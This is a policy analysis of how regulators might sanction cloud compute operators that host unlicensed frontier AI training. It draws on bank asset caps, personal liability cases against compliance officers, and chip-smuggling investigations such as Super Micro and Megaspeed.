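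TD made room under its asset cap by selling loans and investments. It expected to lose about $1.5 billion on these sales, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. By late 2025 its US assets were down to $382 billion (American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*). TD also sold its stake in the broker Charles Schwab and planned to return about C$15 billion of the proceeds to shareholders, several times what it had paid in penalties.

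TD's US bank has recovered well with the cap still in place, making $595 million in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from $35 million a year earlier (American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*). According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026), TD spent $561 million on its US controls this year, expects management's part of the repairs to continue into 2027, and plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve. TD is now spending on controls after resisting for nearly a decade, but these figures don't prove that less criminal money passes through the bank.

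Neither cap has an end date. David Zaring, a law professor quoted in American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*, would prefer caps that expire unless the regulator renews them, because asset caps also hurt people who had little to do with the misconduct. A regulator can also relax a cap to meet customers' needs, as the Federal Reserve did in April 2020 so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

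A cap on chips would hurt an operator much faster than a cap on assets hurts a bank. If Harrow's rivals doubled their computing capacity every year, a capped Harrow would fall as far behind them in about six months as Wells Fargo fell behind Bank of America in seven years. An authority could use short caps of perhaps three or six months and renew them if the operator had not fixed its checks. But capping a big operator when chips are scarce would raise prices for everyone and make over-refusal worse.

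### Why an empty threat weakens the others

In *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage*, Hsu (2023), then acting head of the OCC, set out the agency's four levels of action against a bank: a private notice, a public order that may include a fine, limits on growth or business activities, and finally the forced sale of parts of the bank. Hsu acknowledged that a bank may appear to treat fines as a "cost of doing business". Each level is meant to make the bank take the previous one seriously, so the regulator must be willing to force a sale.

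Some invented figures show why. An authority orders Harrow, now a hyperscaler, to rebuild its customer checks at a cost of $2 billion. If Harrow refuses, the authority imposes a growth cap that would cost Harrow $3 billion. If Harrow ignores the cap, the authority's only remaining step is to withdraw Harrow's permit, which would cost the company $200 billion.

Harrow obeys the cap only if it thinks the chance of losing its permit is above 1.5%:

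$3 billion ÷ $200 billion = 1.5%

If its directors put the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss from ignoring the cap is $1 billion, so they ignore it, and the cap gives them no reason to spend $2 billion on better checks. Suppose the last step were instead a year's suspension of large training runs, which would cost Harrow $10 billion, and the directors saw an even chance that the authority would impose it. The expected loss would be $5 billion. Harrow would obey the cap, and since the cap costs more than the new checks, it would build the checks. The smaller maximum penalty works better because the directors think the authority is much more likely to impose it.

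This exaggerates how openly a real company would defy an authority. Courts can enforce a cap with daily fines, and a listed company that ignored the cap would alarm its investors. Harrow would be more likely to delay. It could miss deadlines, replace its consultants and ask for extensions, confident that nothing much worse would follow.

### Steps short of closure

Banking and telecoms offer several models for penalties between fines and closure. One of the most useful is the BNP Paribas case of 2014. Besides the fines, New York's regulator imposed a one-year suspension on the bank's right to clear dollar payments in the business lines most involved in the misconduct, such as oil and gas finance. BNP had about six months to prepare, and the rest of the bank kept operating.

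| Step | Precedent | Form it could take for Harrow | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside monitor | HSBC, ZTE and TD Bank | An expert tests licence checks and reports to the authority | The monitor depends on Harrow's staff for information |
| Bar on new large customers | Ending a bank's right to offer new insured accounts, which Chopra cites as a possible outcome | Nobody new may rent enough chips to cross the threshold | Existing customers may include the offender |
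| Growth cap | Wells Fargo and TD Bank | No increase in total chip capacity | Raises prices when chips are scarce |
| Suspension of one service or region | BNP Paribas's dollar clearing | No large training runs, or none at the site that hosted Pell | Harrow may move the work to another site |
| Forced transfer of customers | Divestiture, the last of Hsu's four levels | Harrow sells its training business or moves customers to rivals | Rivals may have no spare chips |

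Hsu could call the last step realistic for the biggest US banks because they must identify in advance businesses that they could sell quickly in a crisis. Cloud companies have no such duty. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required them to help customers who want to switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period of up to two months. But customers can switch only if they have somewhere else to run their workloads.

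A training customer forced to change operators could move its data more easily than it could find new chips. A saved copy of a model with a trillion parameters, including what it needs to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second. Finding another 60,000 free chips could take months, and if they are a different make, the developer's engineers may have to rewrite much of the software. Before ordering a forced transfer, an authority would need to know how much capacity other operators had.

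### How much depends on the largest clouds

The cloud market is concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the UK market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. These figures cover cloud computing in general, and specialist companies such as CoreWeave have a larger role in AI training than they suggest. Closing a specialist would do far less harm to hospitals and banks than closing one of the large providers.

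Outages give some idea of what closing a hyperscaler would do. In June 2025 a bug at Google Cloud took down Spotify and many other services for several hours. On 20 October a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases in Virginia disrupted services for about 15 hours, affecting the messaging app Signal, customers of Lloyds Bank and the website of the British tax authority. Nine days later a faulty configuration change at Microsoft caused problems for Alaska Airlines and Heathrow Airport and forced the Scottish Parliament to postpone votes.

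Customers far from Virginia lost service in October because some of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on machines there, so an authority cannot assume that shutting down one region affects only that region. These failures were sudden, and engineers repaired them within a day. An authority could give customers months of warning before withdrawing a permit, but the withdrawal would be permanent, and no one has tested whether thousands of hospitals and banks could move at once.

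Financial regulators have started to prepare for dependence on a few suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors named 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can fine a provider up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it does not co-operate, for at most six months. The maximum fine is therefore about 0.5% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $300 billion. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to suspend or end their use of a provider.

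The UK has had rules for "critical third parties" to the financial system since January 2025. Regulators can bar a designated supplier from taking on new financial customers or from continuing to serve existing ones. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers by the end of 2025.

Neither regime would punish Harrow for hosting Pell, because both aim to keep financial services running. But the EU law makes banks keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how to leave a critical supplier. If hospitals and utilities kept similar registers, a compute authority could find out which services an order would affect before issuing it.

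### Can an authority suspend training alone?

Many would reject the assumption so far that an authority can only harm Harrow by harming its ordinary customers. A large training run is a separate job on a known group of machines, and stopping it does not cut off a hospital's access to its records. Developers save their progress regularly, so a licensed run that is stopped can resume months later from a recent copy. Some of the largest clusters have their own sites. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, for example, opened in 2025 with nearly 500,000 of the company's own chips for one customer, Anthropic.

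The outages do not refute this, because they happened when shared systems broke, and an order to refuse certain jobs would leave those systems working. Harrow already refuses jobs every day when a customer has not paid or has reached its limit.

The separation is harder to make when the same chips also run finished models. Anthropic uses Rainier for both training and inference. If a hospital relies on an AI model running at such a site to summarise patients' notes, an order cutting power to the whole site could affect the hospital. The authority would have to suspend training while allowing inference, and then verify that Harrow was not disguising training as inference. Workload classifiers may not be reliable enough to verify this.

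There is also an economic catch. Suppose Harrow rents out 600,000 chips for large training runs, and the authority forbids such runs for 90 days:

600,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 ≈ $2.6 billion

That is more than four times the maximum fine Harrow would face under the export-control rules for Pell's contract. But if Harrow can rent the same chips for inference at $1.80 an hour, it loses only about $260 million. Most of the harm would then fall on the customers who needed to train, who would lose three months. To keep the pressure on Harrow, the order would have to either keep those chips idle or make Harrow hand over what it earns from them in the meantime. Taking the earnings seems better, because idle chips are wasteful when others are queuing for them.

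A suspension would still harm licensed developers who did nothing wrong. An authority could reduce the harm by letting licensed runs finish and blocking only new ones, while shutting down unlicensed runs immediately. Harrow would then lose business gradually as contracts ended, and developers would have time to book chips elsewhere. On balance, the opposing view remains fairly strong. Suspending training is the strongest sanction that a hyperscaler is likely to believe an authority would impose, provided that the authority works out in advance which machines the suspension covers.

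### When the government is a customer

Governments also rely on the large cloud companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. An official who wanted to suspend one of them would have to consider the effect on the armed forces as well as on the public.

Microsoft's experience suggests how the government's reliance on a cloud provider affects enforcement. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then reorganised its security work and tied some of its executives' pay to security. Federal agencies kept buying its services throughout, and may have had no practical alternative, at least in the short term.

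Much of the most sensitive government work runs in separate data centres, so a suspension of commercial training need not affect it. Suspension is harder when a government trains its own models, or depends on a developer that does, at the site the authority wants to suspend. The government could ask for an exemption on national security grounds that outsiders cannot examine, and Harrow would have good reason to encourage the request. A treaty could require governments to list exempt clusters before any dispute begins and keep them closed to commercial customers, so that an operator could not protect a customer like Pell by hosting it alongside military work.

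## MoneyGram, TSB and Binance: personal liability of compliance officers and executives

Fines and growth caps on a hyperscaler mainly hurt its shareholders, while the managers who ignored the warning signs may keep their jobs and bonuses. An authority can punish those managers without closing a data centre or cutting off a hospital's computing services. Financial regulators have punished three executives whose knowledge and powers differed widely.

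### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram's fraud complaints

MoneyGram transfers money through a worldwide network of agents, many of them shops. While Haider was its chief compliance officer, from 2003 to May 2008, fraudsters persuaded victims, often elderly, that they had won a prize and had to send a fee through MoneyGram to collect it. Some agents took part in the fraud. Haider ran both the Fraud Department, which received thousands of complaints, and the department responsible for reporting suspicious activity to the government. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, he could have used the complaints to suspend or drop the agents involved.

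In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider and sued to enforce it and bar him from the financial industry. MoneyGram had forfeited $100 million two years earlier.

Haider argued that the law required "each financial institution" to have an anti-money-laundering programme and did not mention individuals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Thomas E. Haider* (2016), because another clause allows penalties against any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates the Act, and the programme requirement is not among its exceptions. The court let the case continue without deciding whether Haider had done anything wrong.

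The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day. Because of the time limit for penalties, FinCEN counted only Haider's last 190 days in the job. That gave a maximum of $4.75 million, before adding anything for the more than 40 reports he allegedly failed to file. In May 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Crowell & Moring (2017) thought this was the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual. Haider had also sued the government, alleging that it had leaked the investigation to the media and that the leak had lost him his next job.

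FinCEN lists three admissions by Haider. He did not drop particular outlets after seeing information that "strongly indicated" their complicity. He had no policy for dropping high-risk outlets. He also organised the compliance programme so that the analysts who filed reports generally did not see the Fraud Department's totals for each outlet. This last failing closely resembles Harrow's, where the warning signs were also split between departments.

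FinCEN had accused Haider of wilful violations, but in civil cases under this Act "wilful" includes recklessness. His first admission best fits recklessness, since he saw a serious risk and let it continue. Separating the two sets of information could have been simple negligence, and would have been wilful blindness only if he had done it to keep the analysts from finding out.

### Carlos Abarca and a supplier's letter

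Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a technology company in the same banking group. Online, telephone and branch services failed, affecting 1.9 million customers, and the problems took about eight months to resolve.

Two weeks before the move, SABIS had sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) criticises Abarca for relying on it too heavily. Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen instead of what it had finished. Some tests were incomplete, and SABIS was relying on confirmations from its own suppliers that contained caveats. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, concluded that "reasonable steps"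 required Abarca to do more:

- formally reassess SABIS after problems with services that had already moved to the platform
- obtain enough assurance that SABIS and its suppliers had completed their preparations
- find out whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations

Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's letter, but did not attach it.

The PRA made no finding that he had been reckless or dishonest, so his case belongs on the negligence rung. It also accepted that he had believed throughout that TSB would not move until it was ready, and that he had helped to postpone an earlier date. The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled early:

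£777,357 × 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ £81,620

An executive at a compute operator could easily end up in much the same position as Abarca. This could happen if Pell wrote that it "expects to receive its licence shortly", or a reseller confirmed that all its customers had licences, and the executive accepted the letter without checking the regulator's register.

### Samuel Lim and the customers who came back

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Lim became its first chief compliance officer in April 2018. In March 2023 the CFTC (2023), the US derivatives regulator, sued him, Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, for evading US law. Lim settled for $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

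According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), Binance claimed to restrict American customers while helping the most valuable ones stay. Employees, often at Lim's direction, helped them open "new" accounts with new identity documents. Senior managers, including Lim, told some customers to use newly created shell companies. Lim assured a state regulator that Binance checked its customers, then months later acknowledged in writing that it did no anti-money-laundering screening.

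The CFTC's complaint quotes internal messages. Fortune (2023) reports that Lim wrote of some customers, "They are here for crime", and that the employee in charge of money-laundering reports replied, "we see the bad, but we close 2 eyes." According to The Block's *CFTC's complaint against Binance seeks permanent trading and registration bans*, Lim allegedly advised that a customer with more than $5 million from questionable sources could come back with a new account.

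If the findings are right, Lim acted with intent, the highest rung. Harrow would have done the same by suggesting the three accounts to Pell. Lim's penalty was six times Haider's, but small compared with what Binance could earn from its largest American customers. Zhao, who had more power over the company, pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

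### Naming the responsible person in advance

Large companies can make it hard to establish who was responsible for a failure, because each manager can point to another. To address this, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has since 2016 required banks to allocate certain "prescribed responsibilities" to named senior managers in advance, according to the Bank of England. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the bank gives to the regulator. Abarca's statement covered TSB's information technology and its planning for disruptions, so he could not plausibly argue that overseeing the new platform was somebody else's job.

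Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can also penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, as it does on companies under the "failure to prevent" offences, but moved it to the regulator in 2016, before regulators had used the power. The PRA fined Abarca under a separate conduct rule with a similar test.

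Regulators have rarely used the regime. They fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for his response to an anonymous letter, though Macfarlanes, a law firm, later described Abarca's fine as the first it knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. Abarca's case is closer to what an AI licensing law would need to cover, because it concerned how he had managed a supplier, whereas Staley's concerned something he had personally done.

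### Signing a certificate every year

New York requires banks to certify each year that their systems for detecting money laundering and sanctions breaches meet the state's rules. Mondaq reports that the first draft of this requirement, in December 2015, raised the possibility of criminal penalties for senior officers who signed "incorrect or false" certificates. Because an incorrect certificate could be an honest mistake, the draft exposed even careful officers to prosecution. The final rule dropped that wording, and the board or a senior officer now certifies compliance to the best of their knowledge.

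An officer who must sign a certificate has to ask questions first, and the certificate is evidence if the officer lied. Lim evidently understood this. According to Blockworks' *7 Damning Quotes From the CFTC Binance Lawsuit*, he told colleagues in 2018, in cruder terms, that there was no way he would sign off on compliance with US sanctions. Binance carried on, since no regulator heard of his refusal. A licensing law should therefore treat a missing signature as a warning, and require the operator to tell the regulator why nobody would sign.

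An officer who finds a problem also needs a truthful statement to sign. Since 2023, New York's cybersecurity rules have required the chief executive and the head of security to sign either a certificate of compliance or an acknowledgement of where the company fell short and when it will fix the problem.

### Liability without knowledge

American food and drug law goes further than either system. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a company's violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor even without knowing about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore, although he had delegated the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was fined $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences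 for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

An executive can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. This defence prevents the worst injustice, convicting somebody who had no control over the warehouse, but it may not help an executive who had authority and used it carefully. If Pell passed Harrow's checks with a perfect forgery, the executive in charge of those checks had the power to refuse the order but no reason to. Convicting that executive would be wrong, and the threat of conviction would encourage executives to refuse every unfamiliar customer.

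### The Super Micro prosecution

A compliance team can also be the victim of the crime. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company that made the servers; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The prosecutors did not name the company, but *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as Super Micro Computer.

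The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself, and that the group sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. The group allegedly falsified documents and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a government inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas.

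Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. His trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. In August, Taiwan separately indicted nine people, reportedly including two Super Micro employees, over illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager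 Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Super Micro sells servers and does not rent out computing power, but the same thing could happen at a compute operator. A sales director could invent a customer, forge a licence confirmation and give the compliance team a convincing file. If the head of compliance were automatically liable, the authority would punish the person the sales director had deceived. It would be fairer to ask whether the head of compliance could have checked the licence without relying on documents from the sales department.

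### Evidence on how people respond

Official reviews of the Senior Managers Regime are favourable. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey did not measure how many breaches the regime had prevented. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, found that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In July 2025 the government proposed changes intended to halve the cost of administering the regime.

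Some of the best evidence on managers' liability comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's assets only if the couple married after the laws passed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This supports the view that people are more careful when their own money is at stake. But those managers were usually big shareholders who made the lending decisions, so the result applies better to an operator's chief executive than to its compliance officer.

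Compliance officers worry about their personal liability. In Thomson Reuters' annual surveys in the mid-2010s, about six in ten expected it to increase over the following year. The surveys do not show whether good candidates turned the job down. There is better evidence on the cost of greater liability for American company directors, whose duties and legal exposure increased under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) found that insurance premiums for directors and officers doubled after the Act and directors' pay rose significantly, with small firms bearing a disproportionate share of the cost. If compliance officers' liability increased, a small reseller of computing power might struggle to hire a qualified one.

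Evidence on defensive conduct is strongest in medicine. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found that limits on malpractice liability cut hospital spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. This suggests that some doctors had been ordering treatment mainly to protect themselves. For a compliance officer, the equivalent is refusing a customer or filing an unnecessary report. American Banker's *Fincen Hits Former MoneyGram Exec with $1M Fine* noted that Haider's penalty came when banks were already dropping customers they considered risky, a practice called de-risking, but there is no good evidence that his case made them drop more.

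### Who gains and who pays

The argument for personal penalties is that employees' incentives differ from the company's. Suppose Harrow's head of sales earns a commission of 0.1% on Pell's contract, or $288,000, and owns 0.01% of Harrow's shares. If Harrow paid the maximum export-control fine of $576 million, her shares would lose about $57,600. With a one in ten chance of punishment, her expected loss is only $5,760, so the company's fine gives her little reason to turn Pell away.

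Under Becker's condition, a personal penalty would have to cost her more than $2.88 million to deter her at the same odds. A fine the size of Haider's would be far too small. A five-year ban from a job that pays $400,000 a year could cost her up to $2 million. The ban, a $250,000 fine and the loss of the commission could together cost her about $2.5 million, which is enough to deter her if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. Most of the deterrence comes from the ban. Harrow could more simply withhold her commission until the compliance team had confirmed Pell's licence.

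The company can also undo a personal fine by paying it for the employee. British financial regulators prohibit this, and a licensing law would need to do the same. The law should also require faster decisions. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failure, and Haider settled nine years after he left MoneyGram, too late for the penalty to have much influence on the managers who had replaced him.

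Opponents reply that regulators often punish the compliance officer rather than the person who made the decision. A head of compliance may lack the budget to check customers properly, as at TD Bank, or the power to overrule the sales department. Personal liability also makes over-refusal worse. Compliance officers receive almost none of the profit from a customer, so even a small risk to their careers can outweigh it.

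FinCEN replies that penalising Haider protected the reputation of honest compliance officers. That argument is persuasive for Haider, who had the authority to drop the agents, and even more so for Lim. But it does not address the complaint about officers who lack that authority. Lawmakers could do so by limiting each person's liability to decisions they had the power to make, and by protecting a compliance officer who approved a customer after the regulator confirmed the customer's licence.

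### Signatures for a licence check at Harrow

The table shows how Harrow might divide responsibility for clusters large enough to cross the licensing threshold.

| Person | What they sign | When they are personally liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account manager | The order form, with the licence number and any linked accounts they know of | They knowingly enter false information or help the customer to avoid the check |
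| Head of compliance | A release for each cluster, after confirming the licence and the customer's real owners and resolving red flags | They release it despite a serious warning that they have seen and not resolved |
| Head of data-centre operations | A log showing that every cluster had a release before it started | They knowingly start one without a release |
| Chief operating officer | An annual certificate that lists any gaps in the checks | They do not take reasonable steps to give staff the data, budget and authority they need, or they sign a certificate they know is false |
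| Chief executive | A document that assigns each of these duties to a named person | They leave a duty unassigned, or overrule the head of compliance without a good reason |

Only the two most senior people would be liable for negligence, because they decide how much Harrow spends on its checks and who can stop an order. Their penalty could be a civil fine based on income, like Abarca's. Recklessness could lead to a larger fine and a ban, and prosecutors could charge anyone who knew a run was unlicensed and helped it continue. Strict liability would apply only to the company.

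On the original facts, the chief operating officer would probably pay a fine, because nobody had arranged for the billing team's information to reach the people checking customers. The sales representative who received Pell's email would not be liable, because nobody had told the representative what to do with it. If the head of compliance had asked in writing for a system to link accounts and the chief operating officer had refused to pay for it, the request should protect the head of compliance.

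These penalties work only on people the authorities can reach. Lim lives in Singapore, and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. An operator could give the riskiest duties to an employee in a country outside the treaty, so the law should require the people who sign to live in a member country or accept its courts' jurisdiction.

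## Chip rental chains in Southeast Asia: dividing duties among landlords, server lessors and resellers

Harrow owned its servers, billed Pell directly and received Pell's odd email, so it could have put the warning signs together if it had been better run. In Southeast Asia, one company often owns the building, another owns the servers and a third deals with the customer. The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

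### From a Californian server maker to an Alibaba subsidiary

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the largest deals in 110 internal records that Reuters reviewed. The records, from 2024 and 2025, add up to about $13.3 billion, but that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions.

Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered servers from Aivres Systems. Aivres is a Californian company with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. The Megaspeed group also contracted with Malaysian landlords for space and power, including a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL for 96 megawatts. One of the group's biggest customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

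Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used the equipment or whether the companies obtained any US licences they needed. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

Some of the figures suggest that Speedmatrix ordered servers to fill particular contracts with Apex. One Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres. An agreement worth $1.1 billion, listed among the Apex deals, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each was a standard rack of 72 chips, which performs 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, the order matches the agreement exactly:

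249 × 180 = 44,820 petaflops

At 34% of its peak speed, that equipment would perform 10^26 operations in about 76 days. This one agreement could therefore have supported a training run that crossed the threshold in Harrow's case.

Apex may also have paid for much of the hardware in advance. The records list refundable deposits of $3.64 billion for 1,055 systems, or about $3.5 million each. Speedmatrix's GB300 order, including components, cost about $3.8 million per module. If the systems were similar, the deposits covered most of the purchase price. A server lessor in that position would find it hard to refuse the customer, because it might have to refund money it had already spent.

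### What investigators have established, and what was lawful

The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement of 16 November that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

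On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Commerce did not find that any diversion had occurred. Alibaba maintains that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it co-operated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

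Two activities are at issue. The first is smuggling chips into China, which US law prohibited throughout. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its chips. The second is renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese-owned company over the internet, which Section 744.24 first restricted in November 2026.

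The legality of shipping the chips to Malaysia was more doubtful if they were for a company with a Chinese parent, but Speedmatrix ordered the GB300s in July 2025, when exporters were unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied. If the order went ahead, the matching quantities would help BIS argue that the chips were meant for Apex from the start. The quantities do not show whether anyone had a licence, or that anyone knew one was needed.

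### What each company knew or could have known

By June 2025 Nvidia knew enough to stop selling to Megaspeed. The July order went to Aivres, and no public evidence shows whether Nvidia had told Aivres about its decision. A supplier's private blacklist has little effect if an independent server maker can sell the same chips to the same buyer. Nvidia has since said it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

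Aivres knew who was buying, which chips and how many. It could have asked which customers would use the chips, but the records do not show whether it did. Aivres did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Megaspeed's group had more information than any other company in the chain. It knew Apex's name, how much capacity Apex had ordered, the delivery date and that the contract ran until March 2028. It could therefore have worked out how large a training run Apex could do. It might not have known whether Apex used the chips itself or gave someone else access.

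The landlords knew their tenant and how much power it had reserved. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that one of them, DayOne, leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix and began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending the relationship. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed in February, after the US investigation began. If that is right, at least one landlord acted on a warning nine months before the blacklisting. Both landlords could act on the tenant's identity without knowing what the chips were doing.

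Landlords also have more power to question tenants than their limited view suggests. YTL's agreement required the tenant to provide a bank guarantee of $300 million, a third of the value of the lease. A landlord that can obtain such a guarantee should also be able to obtain the tenant's licence number.

### What each type of operator can observe

A bare-metal lessor rents out whole servers and leaves the customer to install the software. A managed cloud provider also runs the software that assigns work to the chips. The table shows how far each type of operator could check a licence.

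| Operator | What it can observe | Licence check it could make | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colocation landlord | The tenant's name, the space it occupies and the power it uses | Ask for the licence covering any large run, and check the tenant's name against official lists | Who logs in, and whether the chips are training a model |
| Bare-metal lessor | The number and type of chips, how they are connected and the length of the contract | Calculate the largest possible run, and refuse to start the servers without a licence that covers it | How the customer uses the chips, and whether it shares access |
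| Managed cloud | Bills, usage over time and the jobs its software schedules | Add up usage across accounts, and compare the total with the licence | Work at other clouds, and the customers behind a reseller's account |
| Reseller | The end customer's identity, owners and stated purpose | Confirm with the regulator that the licence belongs to that customer | Actual usage, if it only passes on login details |

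A landlord can only roughly estimate the size of a cluster from its power supply. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so DayOne's 18 megawatts could run about 13,000 of them. At 34% of peak speed, they would need almost nine months to perform 10^26 operations. A GB300 rack uses roughly 140 kilowatts, so the same supply could run almost 130 racks, which would need only about five months. The landlord couldn't distinguish between these cases without knowing which chips its tenant had installed.

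Landlords are much better placed to detect server smuggling than unlicensed training. If a tenant claims to have 2,000 servers in the building, someone can count them. But a remote training run leaves every server in place, so a landlord could pass that inspection while hosting an unlicensed run.

### Which providers would the Remote Access Security Act cover?

A law that applies only to "cloud providers" may miss some of these companies. The Senate version of the pending Remote Access Security Act covers foreign persons of concern who use "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent processing power and run their own software on it. The bill takes its definition of the term from NIST, the US standards agency.

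The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, considers this too narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a company could train the same model on "platform as a service", in which the provider manages more of the software. IAPS would add such platforms and any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. The House version appears to go further and include finished software that people use online. IAPS warns that a law this broad could give the government sweeping power over ordinary software and let BIS control access to American AI models.

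IAPS's objection to the Senate text is convincing and applies equally to AI licensing. Managed clouds have the best usage data, so it would be perverse to exempt them while regulating a lessor that only hands over the servers. Finished software matters much less to a licensing law, because someone who asks a chatbot a question is not training a frontier model.

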